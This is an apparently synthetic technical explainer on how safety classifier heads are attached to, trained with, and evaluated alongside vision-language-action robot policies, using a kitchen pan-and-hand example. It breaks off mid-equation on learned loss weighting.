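# Safety Classifiers Attached to Robot Policies: How They Are Trained and What They Guarantee

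## What a safety head is and how it can be connected to a robot policy

A safety head is a small neural network attached to the larger network that controls a robot. It takes in what the larger network computes about a scene and outputs a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates the risk of some unsafe event. Researchers train safety heads on labelled examples, much as they would any classifier. Some use the number only during training, while others use it to stop the robot's arm.

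Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot with one arm and a couple of cameras to move a pan from the front burner to the back one. While the arm carries the pan, a second person reaches for the salt, putting a hand near the pan's path. The robot could continue straight through, go around, or wait. A safety label for this scene might record whether the pan will touch the hand if the robot carries out a given motion. A network can learn to predict that label, but whether this makes the hand any safer depends on how the prediction affects the arm's motion.

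### From images and words to motion

The controller in this example is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a neural network that takes images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides these networks into three parts. A visual encoder turns patches of each camera image into vectors of numbers. A language model, of the kind used in chatbots, processes those vectors together with the words of the instruction and often the robot's joint positions. A decoder, also called the action head, then turns the result into motor commands. The part of the network before separate outputs branch off is called the backbone, and the numbers it produces are its features. Developers usually start from a vision-language model already trained on web data, so the backbone has processed many pictures of hands and pans before it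 controls an arm.

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy as π(A_t | o_t). Here o_t holds the current images, the instruction and the robot's own state, and A_t = [a_t, …, a_{t+H−1}] is an action chunk, the sequence of H future actions that the policy outputs at once. Most VLA policies observe only the current time step, so the input does not directly show whether the hand is moving in or out. Chunks can also be long. In *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model Fine-Tuning with Structured Stage and Keyframe Supervision*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use chunks of 50 actions, about two seconds of motion at their frame rate. Robots often execute only the first part of a chunk before computing a new one, but the commands in that part do not change if the hand moves.

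Action heads come in three main kinds. Token-based heads divide each dimension of movement into bins and pick a bin the way a language model picks its next word, which reuses existing machinery but decodes slowly. Regression heads output the movement values directly in a single pass. Flow-matching heads start from random noise and move it in several small steps towards a plausible trajectory; Kadam and Parsa describe this as the current default in frontier systems. The choice matters when more than one motion is right. If half the people who demonstrated a task passed the pan to the left of a hand and half to the right, a regression head trained with squared error minimizes its error by averaging the two paths, and the average path runs through the hand. A flow-matching head can sample a path on one side or the other.

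### Imitation learning and the action loss

Most VLA policies learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task, developers record what the cameras saw and what the arm did, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces the recorded actions. The basic action loss is

L_act = −Σ_t log π(a_t | o_≤t, ℓ),

where ℓ is the instruction and o_≤t is everything observed so far. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. A regression head uses the distance between predicted and demonstrated actions instead. For flow matching, Xu and colleagues mix a demonstrated chunk a_0 with random noise ε to get a_τ = (1 − τ)a_0 + τε, and train the network to predict the direction a_0 − ε, which leads from the noise back to the demonstration. At run time the head starts from pure noise and follows its own predicted directions.

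No term in any of these losses refers to the hand. An absolute-distance loss penalises a three-centimetre error towards the hand and a three-centimetre error away from it equally. The policy learns to avoid hands only to the extent that the recordings include hands and the demonstrators avoided them. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of world-action models, which predict future video along with actions, because their demonstrations rarely contain collisions, slips or drops and their training objectives never supervise risk. Safety labels are an attempt to supply this missing information about risk.

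### The head and its loss

Write h for the backbone's features. The simplest safety head computes p = σ(w·h + b), a weighted sum of the features which the logistic function σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. In practice researchers often add a layer or two. Each training example pairs the features with a label y, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

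L_safe = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Suppose the pan would have touched the hand, so y = 1, and the head output p = 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the head had output 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11.

A head that receives only a description of the scene gives one score per scene, so in the kitchen it would assign the same risk to swinging the pan through and to holding still. An action-conditioned safety head also receives the proposed chunk, so it can score the two motions differently. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes one that outputs a probability of obstacle contact for each of the eight steps in a chunk. Shan and colleagues' test set includes 101 pairs of cases that share the same state and differ only in the proposed motion, which a head without the action as an input has to score the same.

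### Four connections

Developers can connect the head to the policy in four ways, and can combine them.

Connection (a) uses the head only in training. Developers minimise a joint loss, L_act + λL_safe, where the loss weight λ sets how strongly the safety loss counts. Both terms adjust the backbone's weights, so the safety labels affect motion indirectly, by changing the features that the action head works from. The safety loss favours features from which a classifier can tell that the hand is in danger, but it contains no information about what the arm should do instead.

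There is decent evidence that training an extra head can change a policy's behaviour even when the head is not run afterwards. Xu and colleagues added two heads to a VLA policy, one that classifies whether the robot is moving freely or handling an object, and one that predicts the joint positions when the gripper next opens or closes. They gave each loss a weight of 0.01 and did not run the heads at test time. Average success over ten simulated two-arm tasks rose from 52.4% to 59.8%. Neither label concerns safety, though, and the predicted joint positions are very nearly an action target, unlike a collision label, so it remains unclear whether a risk label would change behaviour in the right direction. *READ* (2026) applies the same arrangement to driving with a label that does describe risk, a map of hazard around the car, and its trajectory decoder also runs unchanged after training.

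Path (a) exists only if the gradient of the safety loss, which determines how training adjusts each network weight, reaches the backbone. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robotics contest, lets the gradients of all its extra heads through and uses small loss weights to keep them from dominating. A stop-gradient blocks this path, so a head can use the backbone's features without its loss changing the backbone. Training a simple classifier, called a probe, on an already frozen network has the same effect.

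Connection (b) is a monitor that only reports. *SAFE* (2025) trains a network of one or two layers on a VLA policy's internal features to output a failure score, and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reads a risk score from a frozen driving policy and issues an alert. These monitors need little computation. The one in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reuses activations the policy already computes, and Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that theirs takes under a millisecond per step.

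With a stop-gradient in place, the labels used to train a monitor cannot affect the robot's motion. Given the same inputs and random noise, the policy outputs the same action chunk with or without the head, so a warning light can come on while the robot keeps moving a pan. Any protection comes from a person or program that responds in time, which is why Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early only if it comes no later than the moment of failure. Their probe and *SAFE* both learn to predict task failure, which doesn't cover every safety problem. If the robot brushes the pan against someone's hand on the way to the right burner, the task still counts as a success.

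Connection (c) is a gate, a rule that blocks or replaces an action when the score passes a threshold. *CoFreeVLA* (Liu, Ou and Zhang, 2026) uses a head that scores the risk that a two-armed robot will strike itself or an object it is holding. The head reads a visual feature from the VLA backbone, the positions of the arms and grippers, and the proposed chunk. When the score is above an upper threshold, the controller blocks the motion and computes a short recovery movement. It returns control to the policy only after the score has stayed at or below a lower threshold for several cycles. Between the two thresholds, the controller slows the arm in proportion to the score. If the thresholds were 0.2 and 0.5, a score of 0.3 would leave the arm at 40% of the commanded speed.

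Shan and colleagues put their gate outside the policy. The policy proposes an action chunk, and its video component predicts the resulting scene. A separate network then scores the chunk's risk from the current and predicted images, the robot's state and the commands. This network uses none of the policy's internal features, so it is a safety head only in a loose sense. However, its training hazards include a knife moving towards a person's hand, which is close to the kitchen case. If the risk is high, the arm makes a limited retreat and the policy proposes another chunk.

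In a gate, the label affects motion through the score and the rule, and the policy's weights can stay unchanged. The policy's later proposals may still change because the robot operates in a closed loop, where its actions determine what it observes next. After a retreat, for example, the cameras show a different scene. Liu and colleagues also use their risk score to give dangerous demonstrations less weight when they fine-tune the policy. This use of a safety label differs from a gate because it changes what the policy learns to imitate and would work without a head at run time.

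Connection (d) feeds the head's output back into the action head, so that it affects the action while the policy is still computing it. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, do this with a frozen driving policy that has a flow-matching head. Simple readouts of the policy's visual features estimate whether an obstacle lies ahead and how far away it is. A formula turns the estimate into a penalty E on trajectories that run past a safe stopping point, and each step of the sampler becomes

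x_{k+1} = x_k + Δt·v − η∇E(x_k),

where x_k is the partly formed trajectory, v is the direction the policy would have followed anyway, and η sets the strength of the correction. Applied to the kitchen, every refinement step would pull the pan's trajectory back a little from the hand.

A weaker form of the same connection gives the policy risk as an additional input. A second design in *READ* adds risk tokens to a VLA driving model, and the trajectory planner can use them. Kadam and Parsa describe a related design in which the policy receives an estimate of how much better than expected an action turned out. In these designs, training determines how much the action head uses the added input, whereas the penalty in the sampler acts on the trajectory regardless of what the policy has learned. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026)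 intervenes slightly earlier, on the features before the action head decodes them.

### Measuring the head and measuring the robot

Suppose the kitchen robot runs 200 episodes of five chunks each, with the head connected as a monitor whose warnings nobody acts on. Someone then reviews the recordings and marks every chunk in which the pan touched a hand. In the invented counts below, the 1,000 chunks are grouped by the score the head gave them beforehand.

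| Score from the head | Unsafe chunks | Safe chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 40 | 95 |
| 0.2 up to 0.5 | 6 | 190 |
| Below 0.2 | 4 | 665 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the head flags. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, which at the same threshold is 95 of 950, or 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises recall to 92% and the false-alarm rate to 30%. Accuracy is a poor guide when unsafe cases are rare. At the 0.5 threshold, the head classifies 89.5% of chunks correctly, but a head that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly.

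AUROC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table gives 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. If scores within a band are treated as tied, the unsafe chunk scores higher in the equivalent of 41,990 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. For comparison, the better of the two detectors in *SAFE* averages 0.78 on simulated tasks it was not trained on.

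False-alarm rates should be compared only when they count the same unit. Podolinsky and colleagues count whole runs, so a successful run becomes a false alarm if it crosses the threshold at any step. Counted that way, the kitchen head's false-alarm rate would probably be well above 10%, because each episode gives it five chances to raise a false alarm.

The violation rate is the share of episodes in which the robot breaks a stated safety condition, such as touching a hand, so it describes the robot rather than the head. If the 50 unsafe chunks fell in 40 of the 200 episodes, the rate is 20%, even if the head flagged every unsafe chunk, because nothing acted on the flags. Measuring the rate requires only episodes and a clear condition, not a classifier. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that a physical arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 episodes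 without a protective filter and in 3 of 16 with one. The samples are small, but these counts measure contact directly. A success rate does not, because a policy can finish its task while knocking over unrelated objects.

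## What the safety label means and where labels come from

If the kitchen robot knocks over a glass but still delivers the pan, a head trained to predict task failure should give the run a low score, and a head trained to predict collisions should give it a high one. Researchers might call either one a safety head, so the meaning of a score depends on what the label records.

### Four targets

An instruction label records whether someone has asked for something harmful, such as pressing a hot pan against another person's hand. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for VLA policies, includes tasks that test whether a model refuses malicious instructions. A scene label records whether a hazard is present, such as a hand close to a hot pan. An action label records whether a proposed motion will break a stated safety condition within the next H steps. An outcome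 label records whether the episode will end in task failure.

The table applies all four to the kitchen, at the moment just before the robot does what the first column describes.

| What happens | Harmful instruction | Hazard in the scene | Violation within H steps | Task failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm swings the pan into the hand and on to the burner | no | yes | yes | no |
| The arm waits until the hand has gone, then moves the pan | no | yes | no | no |
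| Told to press the pan against the hand, the arm stays still | yes | yes | no | yes |
| With nobody nearby, the pan tips over a glass and reaches the burner | no | yes | yes | no |
| In an empty kitchen, the arm puts the pan down short of the burner | no | no | no | yes |

The first two rows have the same instruction, scene and final result, and differ only in the action label. The two "yes" entries in the row with the glass depend on someone having listed glasses among the things the robot must not hit. If the safety condition mentions only people, both entries become "no".

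In practice, robot policies often complete a task unsafely. In the real-robot trials of *SafeDojo*, a comparison policy trained without any safety constraint moved a bowl to a plate in nine of ten attempts, but avoided touching a box in the way in only four of those nine. Across five such tasks, it averaged 66% success, and 22% success without contact. Labelling the attempts by task outcome would mark most of those collisions as successes.

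The label's meaning also depends on the length of H. If H is no longer than the action chunk, the label depends on the proposed motion and on what nearby people and objects do. If H is longer, the label also depends on chunks the policy has not computed yet, so it partly describes the policy. Outcome labels depend on the policy most. If developers improve the policy, old outcome labels may no longer describe what it would do from the same starting point. A pan swung straight at a hand would still hit it, so a short-horizon label for that motion would remain correct.

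### Why a scene label cannot rank two actions

With o for the observation and A for the proposed action chunk, as before, the scene label and the action label are

y_scene = s(o) and y_action = c(o, A),

where c(o, A) is 1 if carrying out A from o breaks the safety condition within H steps. The person may move unpredictably, so the same pair of o and A can end in contact on one occasion and not on another. In that case the head can at best learn the probability of contact.

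A scene head f(o) doesn't receive the action A, so it must give the same score to swinging the pan and to waiting. Suppose the training data contain ten recordings of nearly identical kitchens, and the pan touched the hand in two of them. Cross-entropy is lowest when the head outputs 0.2 for this scene, so it outputs 0.2 whether the robot swings the pan or waits. An action-conditioned head could output 0.9 for the swing and 0.05 for the wait.

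A high AUROC can hide this limitation. Kitchens with a hand near the pan produce more contacts than empty kitchens, so a scene head may rank chunks from different scenes well. But it gives all chunks from the same scene the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 if the test compares only safe and unsafe chunks from the same scene. If the head were used as a gate, it would stop the arm whenever a hand was close, even if the policy had proposed moving the pan away.

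"Unsafe scene" also has more than one definition. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses one from control theory, in which a state is unsafe only if every available course of action eventually leads to a violation. By that definition the kitchen with the hand in it is safe, because the arm can wait, but a label that records only whether a hazard is present would mark it as unsafe.

A head that receives the action as an input may still ignore it unless the labels vary with the action. If every motion near a hand gets the same label, the head can reach a low loss without using the motion. A recording shows only one motion per scene, so it doesn't show what any other motion would have done. In a simulator, developers can return to a saved state and try both swinging and waiting.

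### Contact checks, rules and human annotators

A physics simulator tracks the position of every object, so a program can check at each step whether the arm is touching something it should avoid. *SafeDojo* gets the labels for its safety head from checks like these. The labels are exact about simulated contact, but contact is not the same as harm, and this is the typical source of error. A pan that grazes a sleeve and a pan that crushes a finger both get a 1, while a pan that passes a centimetre from the hand gets a 0. Simulated pans and people also move differently from real ones, so a label that is correct in the simulator can be wrong in a real kitchen.

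Formal rules can cover near misses. A task definition in *LIBERO-Safety* includes safety constraints, which are conditions on the state that must be true at every time step, such as a minimum clearance between the robot and an obstacle. In the kitchen example, a rule might require the pan to stay at least 10 cm from any hand. If d_t is the distance from the pan to the nearest hand at step t, a program can label a recorded chunk as unsafe when any of d_t, …, d_{t+H−1} is below 10 cm.

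Most labeling errors now come from how the rule is worded. A robot handing someone a spoon has to come within 10 cm of a hand, so a carelessly written rule would label every handover unsafe. An object that no rule mentions, such as a glass, never produces a label. Outside a simulator, a program must also estimate distances from sensor data, and small errors near the threshold flip the label.

People can recognise hazards for which nobody wrote a rule, but they disagree about when a hazard begins. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household robot videos, had annotators mark when the robot's motion first headed towards danger, when harm became highly probable, and when harm occurred. On 235 videos marked by two people, their times differed on average by 1.09 seconds for the start of the danger, 0.80 seconds for when harm became highly probable, and 1.94 seconds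 for when it occurred. Annotators then reviewed 238 videos with conflicting labels to settle the final labels.

These gaps are large compared with an action chunk. At Xu and colleagues' rate of 50 actions in about two seconds, a gap of 0.80 seconds covers 20 actions. Two careful people could therefore give opposite labels to many chunks in one video. Annotators who have seen how a video ends may also judge its early frames more harshly than anyone would have at the time.

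### Vision-language models as judges

Using a vision-language model to label whether a robot's behaviour looks dangerous is much cheaper than paying a person to do it. *HomeSafe-Bench* gives some idea of how reliable these labels are. Its 438 videos come from a simulator and a video generator, and each contains a hazard, such as a robot putting a sealed container in a microwave. The model receives two seconds of video at a time and must output either "safe" or the time at which the danger starts.

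Pu and colleagues count a warning as premature if it comes before the robot's motion starts heading towards danger, and as optimal if it comes between that moment and 0.2 seconds before the point of no return. The table gives their results for three general models and for HD-Guard, their own monitor, in which a small model runs continuously and passes doubtful cases to a larger one.

| Model | Any warning | Premature warning | Warning in the optimal window |
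|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0% | 53.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| HD-Guard | 86.5% | 24.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 37.9% | 13.9% |

The apparently high recall in the first column is not very informative, because every video contains a hazard and a program that raised a warning on the first frame of each would score 100%. Without safe videos, the benchmark can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate for safe episodes. The last column is more informative, and the best model tested reached only 22% on it. The general models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

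Whether an early warning is a mistake depends on whether the label is meant to describe the scene or the robot's action. In one video, a robot lowers frozen food into hot oil, starting its motion towards the oil at 3.6 seconds. InternVL3.5-8B gave its warning at 2.0 seconds. That is reasonable for a scene label, since the hot oil was already there, but wrong for an action label, because the robot had not yet begun the dangerous movement. A developer who used these answers to train an action-conditioned head would train the head to flag harmless motions near a stove.

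Models also miss hazards that involve no sudden movement. As a robot placed a sealed container in a microwave, GPT-5.1 described the motion as gentle and output "safe" throughout.

Tayal and Nambi report a related weakness in smaller judges. They had models with 2 and 8 billion parameters rate individual hazards in each frame, such as how close the nearest obstacle was. On frames from shortly before contact, where good labels matter most for a safety head, the combined ratings reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and the list of questions.

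The 0.2-second allowance in the definition of a timely warning suits only a robot that can stop that fast. In another of the videos, HD-Guard flagged a spill from a watering can at 2.33 seconds, before the water hit a radio at 2.60 seconds, but the robot did not stop until 3.89 seconds. A label for "too late to intervene" should therefore use the robot's measured stopping delay.

### Generated accidents

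Nobody can ethically film robots injuring people for training data, so *ROBOSHACKLES* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates such scenes from DROID, an open collection of real robot recordings. A vision-language model describes a recording and writes an editing instruction. An image editor then changes the first frame, for example by replacing a mug in the gripper with a kitchen knife and, if no person is visible, adding a human hand where the mug was going. A video generator then produces a video of the accident from the edited frame.

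The other categories are a person's whole body in danger, fire, electrical appliances near water, overflowing sinks and falling objects. Generated videos often contain objects that float, pass through each other or appear from nowhere, so reviewers check each clip and discard those with severe faults or a label that doesn't match the video. This leaves 7,200 hazardous clips. Training uses 6,000 of these and 6,000 ordinary DROID demonstrations, and the remaining 1,200 hazardous clips form the test set.

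The unsafe label applies to the whole clip. For every unsafe clip, the target action the policy learns to imitate is no motion. The training code labels a chunk unsafe whenever its target is no motion. A harmless demonstration in which the arm pauses for a full 16-step chunk could therefore also be labeled unsafe.

The test uses the same standard and counts a policy's output as unsafe if any of its first six action dimensions exceeds 0.01 in absolute value at any predicted step. Ten of thirteen existing policies were unsafe in all 1,200 scenes. Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned another of the thirteen, WoG, on their data, and its unsafe rate fell from 98.92% to 9.67%. After fine-tuning, the rate was 0.5% for knives near hands and 18% for falling objects.

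These figures measure how often a policy freezes. An arm that carried the knife away from the hand would count as unsafe, and an arm that never moved would get a perfect score. So the 100% rates are not evidence that the policies would have hurt someone in every scene. They do show that the policies almost never refuse by staying still, which is still useful to know.

A network trained on generated data could also learn to detect traces of editing instead of hazards such as the knife. Every unsafe training clip passed through an image editor and a video generator, while every safe one came straight from a camera, so detecting the editing would lower the loss. The test set cannot rule this out because it contains only generated hazards.

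The check on ordinary tasks also can't show whether the policy is reacting to hazards or to editing traces, because none of the simulated scenes contain those traces. The fine-tuned WoG still works in a standard simulator, although its average success on one robot falls from 46.9% to 43.8% in the paper's main text and rises to 49.0% in the supplement. A better check would include harmless edits, such as swapping the mug for a wooden spoon, and count how often the policy freezes.

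### Copying one outcome to every frame

Episode outcomes are probably the easiest labels to collect. Someone marks each run as failed or successful, and the training code copies the mark to every frame. Suppose a 200-step run fails at step 150, when the pan slips and lands on a glass. With chunks of eight steps, the chunks that begin at steps 143 to 150 include the slip. A correct action label would be 1 for those eight frames and 0 for the other 192, but the copied label is 1 for all 200.

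The 142 frames before the dangerous chunks show the arm standing still, reaching for the handle and lifting the pan without trouble. Suppose that 20 of 100 such runs fail and that the opening frames look alike in all of them. The head's best output on those opening frames is then 0.2. This is the correct probability that the run will eventually fail, but it is far too high as an estimate of the danger in the next eight steps, and a gate with a threshold of 0.2 would block the robot before it moved.

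The last 50 frames distort evaluation in a different way, because they show a broken glass, which is easy to recognise. If the test data also use copied labels, detecting accidents that have already happened can raise a head's AUROC, even though a warning at that point is too late to help.

Tayal and Nambi copy episode labels to frames, but they limit the effect of wrong labels by fitting only two numbers to them, which rescale the ratings from their vision-language model. Rescaling can shift the boundary between safe and unsafe, but it doesn't change the ranking of frames as long as higher ratings still mean more danger. They also use the episode labels to find pairs of frames that the ratings seem to put in the wrong order, and a larger model proposes new rating questions from those pairs, so mistakes in the copied labels can still affect the ranking. Another option is to mark the moment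 of failure and label only the frames shortly before it, but someone has to find that moment, and annotators disagree about the timing.

### Few accidents in the data

Demonstrations contain few unsafe cases because the people who record them avoid accidents and usually delete runs that contain one. To exclude collisions, Cui and colleagues used a motion planner to compute 500 candidate trajectories for each of 40 tasks under a no-collision constraint, and people then screened the results. The final dataset has 19,664 demonstrations and no collisions. It is suitable for imitation, but a safety head trained on it alone could minimise its loss by always outputting 0, because every label would be 0.

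A scene head can also learn a misleading association from demonstrations. A careful demonstrator steers around any hand that comes near the pan, so in the recordings a nearby hand is almost always followed by a safe outcome. The head may learn that hands near pans are harmless, even though the demonstrator's steering is what prevented harm.

Developers respond by collecting unsafe cases deliberately. *SafeDojo* uses 750 simulated trajectories with a collision and 750 without for each group of tasks, and Yin and colleagues use equal numbers of generated accidents and ordinary demonstrations. Alternatively, developers can keep the data as they are and make each unsafe example count more. With a positive-class weight w, the loss becomes

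L_safe = −[w·y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

In the kitchen counts given earlier, 50 of 1,000 chunks were unsafe. Without weighting, a head that outputs 0.05 for every chunk has an average loss of about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for one that always outputs 0.5, so early training mostly teaches the head to output a low probability for every chunk. Setting w to the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, here 950/50 = 19, gives both classes equal total weight. *SafeDojo* weights the rare frames that show a completed task this way when it trains its success classifier.

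Weighting changes what the score means. If the true probability of a violation is q, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With w = 19, a chunk with a true risk of 1% scores about 0.16, one with 5% scores 0.50, and one with 20% scores about 0.83. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the chunk has average risk for this kitchen, and reading it as a 50% chance of injury would overestimate the danger tenfold. Training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe chunks, drawn at random from each class, has the same effect.

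For a perfectly trained head, weighting leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so AUROC cannot be used to detect it. Developers who know w can recover the probability with q = p / (p + w(1 − p)), provided the head fits its weighted training data well and accidents are as common in use as in the original data. Otherwise they need new data from normal operation to find the probability that a score of 0.5 corresponds to.

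### Interventions hide the outcomes

Those fresh data become harder to get once a gate is running. At a threshold of 0.5, the kitchen head flagged 135 of the 1,000 chunks, 40 unsafe and 95 safe. If a gate had blocked all 135, nobody would have learned which ones were unsafe. Assuming the other chunks stayed the same, the new recordings would contain 865 completed chunks, 10 of them unsafe. The observed share of unsafe chunks would drop from 5% to about 1.2%, although the policy's proposals were as dangerous as before.

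Each simple way of labelling the blocked chunks introduces an error. If developers label them safe because no contact occurred, 40 dangerous motions enter the next training set as harmless examples, and the retrained head learns not to flag motions it used to catch. If they label all 135 unsafe because the gate blocked them, the 95 false alarms enter the training set as hazards. If they leave the blocked chunks out, the head gets no new examples from the range of scores where the gate intervenes, and nobody can measure its recall or false-alarm rate from the recordings. The same problem arises when a person grabs the arm or presses the stop button, because the recording doesn't show what the motion would have done.

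A simulator can recover some of the missing labels by starting from the blocked state and running the proposed chunk, though simulated motion differs from real motion. On a real robot, developers could replace the hand with a foam one and let a random tenth of the flagged chunks run. Each of these would count ten times in the analysis, to represent itself and nine blocked chunks. With 135 flagged chunks, this gives only about 14 observed outcomes, four of them unsafe on average, so the estimates would be rough until the robot had run for much longer.

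## Training the safety head together with the action loss

Developers who have safety labels can train the safety head in the same run as the policy by minimising the joint loss L_act + λL_safe. The effect on the robot depends on which weights each term adjusts. At every training step, the software computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, controls how far they move.

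### Where each gradient goes

Write θ_b, θ_a and θ_s for the weights of the backbone, the action head and the safety head. The action loss depends only on θ_b and θ_a, and the safety loss only on θ_b and θ_s, so one training step makes these changes:

θ_s ← θ_s − ηλ ∂L_safe/∂θ_s

θ_a ← θ_a − η ∂L_act/∂θ_a

θ_b ← θ_b − η(g_act + λg_safe)

Here g_act and g_safe are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the backbone's weights. The action head's update contains no safety term, so the safety labels affect the action head only through the backbone.

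For the head p = σ(w·h + b), the gradient of the safety loss with respect to the features h is (p − y)w. If the pan would touch the hand (y = 1) and the head outputs 0.2, the gradient is −0.8w, so the training step tends to move the scene's features in the direction of w. If the head outputs 0.9, the gradient is one eighth as large. Safe examples move the features in the opposite direction. This makes safe and unsafe cases easier to separate but doesn't by itself make the motion safer.

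An action-conditioned head trains the same way if the action chunk it receives comes from a recording. If developers instead give it the chunk the policy generates and let the gradient pass through that chunk, the safety loss also adjusts the action head, which in effect changes the policy's training target.

### What a value of λ means

A value such as λ = 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of both losses. If the action loss is a squared position error, changing the unit from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 10,000, and λ must grow by the same factor to keep the two losses in balance. Summing the error over a chunk of 50 actions instead of averaging it multiplies the action loss by 50. Giving extra weight to the rare unsafe examples makes the safety loss larger.

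Many robot recordings have no safety label, so the share of labelled samples in a batch also affects training. If 16 of 128 samples are labelled and the code divides the sum of their safety losses by 128, a nominal λ of 0.1 is effectively 0.0125. Dividing by 16 keeps the weight at 0.1, but the safety gradient varies more between batches because it is averaged over only 16 samples.

Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. The safety head's weights receive only the safety gradient, so this division largely cancels λ for them. The backbone receives both gradients, and their proportions still depend on λ as well as on the gradients' sizes. Two papers that both report λ = 0.1 may therefore have trained their backbones very differently. The ratio λ|g_safe|/|g_act|, where |g| is the length of a gradient, would be more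 useful to report.

Developers sometimes copy λ from earlier work. In *From Spatial to Actions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) took λ = 0.01 from a previous paper for their policy, FALCON, and also tested 0.05. They used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts five tasks in a row. With λ = 0.01, the robot completed 3.91 tasks on average and finished all five in 62.2% of 1,000 sequences. With λ = 0.05, it completed 3.87 on average and finished all five in 60.4%. If we treat the sequences as independent, the standard error of this 1.8-point difference is about 2.2 points, so the test doesn't show that either value is better.

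The training loss fluctuated more when λ was 0.05, but the plotted total includes a term multiplied by λ, so it could fluctuate more even if the predictions were no less stable. FALCON's λ also balances two parts of the demonstrated action, the gripper's open-or-close command and the arm's pose, rather than weighting a safety loss. A safety loss could be much more sensitive to its weight.

### When the two gradients conflict

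A backbone step that lowers the safety loss may raise the action loss. The cosine of the angle φ between the two gradients measures this. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For a small step, the backbone's update changes the action loss by approximately

ΔL_act ≈ −η(|g_act|² + λ|g_act||g_safe| cos φ).

Suppose the action gradient has length 1, the safety gradient has length 4, and the cosine is −0.3. The bracket is then 1 − 1.2λ. At λ = 0.1 it equals 0.88, so the action loss falls at 88% of its normal rate. At λ = 1 it equals −0.2, so the action loss rises. The action loss starts to rise once λ exceeds 1/1.2, or about 0.83. In general, when the cosine is negative, this threshold is |g_act|/(|g_safe||cos φ|).

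λ also has a lower limit, because the same step changes the safety loss by about −η(16λ − 1.2), which is a decrease only if λ is above 0.075. At λ = 0.01, the backbone's steps would raise the safety loss slightly, and any improvement would have to come from the safety head's own weights. These figures count only the backbone and hold only for small steps, but they show that the action loss can almost entirely determine the backbone's updates when λ is very small.

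Conflicts of this size occur in robot policies. Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ATI-VLA*, trained a policy to predict future observations along with actions and compared the gradients of the two losses on the shared weights. The cosine averaged −0.29, and 39% of the gradient pairs had a negative cosine. The other 61% were at zero or above, so the negative ones must have averaged about −0.74 or lower, which is a strong conflict. For DreamVLA, an earlier policy that also predicts aspects of the future, the average was −0.23, with 43% negative.

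Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two losses favour different features. Predicting an image requires details such as background texture and lighting, which mostly don't matter for moving the arm. A safety loss could cause a similar problem if the demonstrated actions rarely depended on where people's hands were, because the action loss would then do little to preserve that information. Developers can't infer the cosine for a collision label from these results, so they would have to measure it on their own policy.

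### Fixed weights and schedules

A fixed λ is the simplest option and adds no computation to a training step, but choosing its value requires a full training run for each candidate. Zhang and colleagues note that validation losses do not fully correlate with how well a policy performs over long sequences, so developers also have to test each candidate on a robot or in a simulator.

A λ that works at the start can also become too large later. If the action gradient shrinks from 1 to 0.25 as the policy fits the demonstrations, while the safety gradient and the cosine stay the same, the upper limit on λ drops from 0.83 to 0.21. A fixed λ of 0.5 would then begin to raise the action loss partway through training.

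A schedule changes the weight over time. A typical warm-up is

λ_t = λ_max · min(1, t/T),

which raises the weight from zero to λ_max over the first T steps. This is useful because a new safety head starts with random weights, so its first gradients push the features in an arbitrary direction. A stricter version blocks the safety gradient from the backbone until the head has learned something, and only then lets it through. Zhang and colleagues use a similar two-stage procedure for a different addition, a module that supplies information about depth and geometry. They first train only the small layers that connect it to the policy, and then train those layers and the vision-language model together.

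Developers can also lower the weight towards the end, so that the last part of training improves only the actions. These later steps may undo the changes that the safety labels made to the features. Either schedule adds at least one more number to choose, the length T, and testing it takes more training runs.

### Learned weights

Uncertainty weighting lets training choose the balance. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla introduced it in 2018 for networks that perform several vision tasks at once. With a regression loss for the actions and a classification loss for safety, the total becomes

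L = L_act/(2σ_a²) + L_safe/σ_s² + ln σ_a + ln σ_s,

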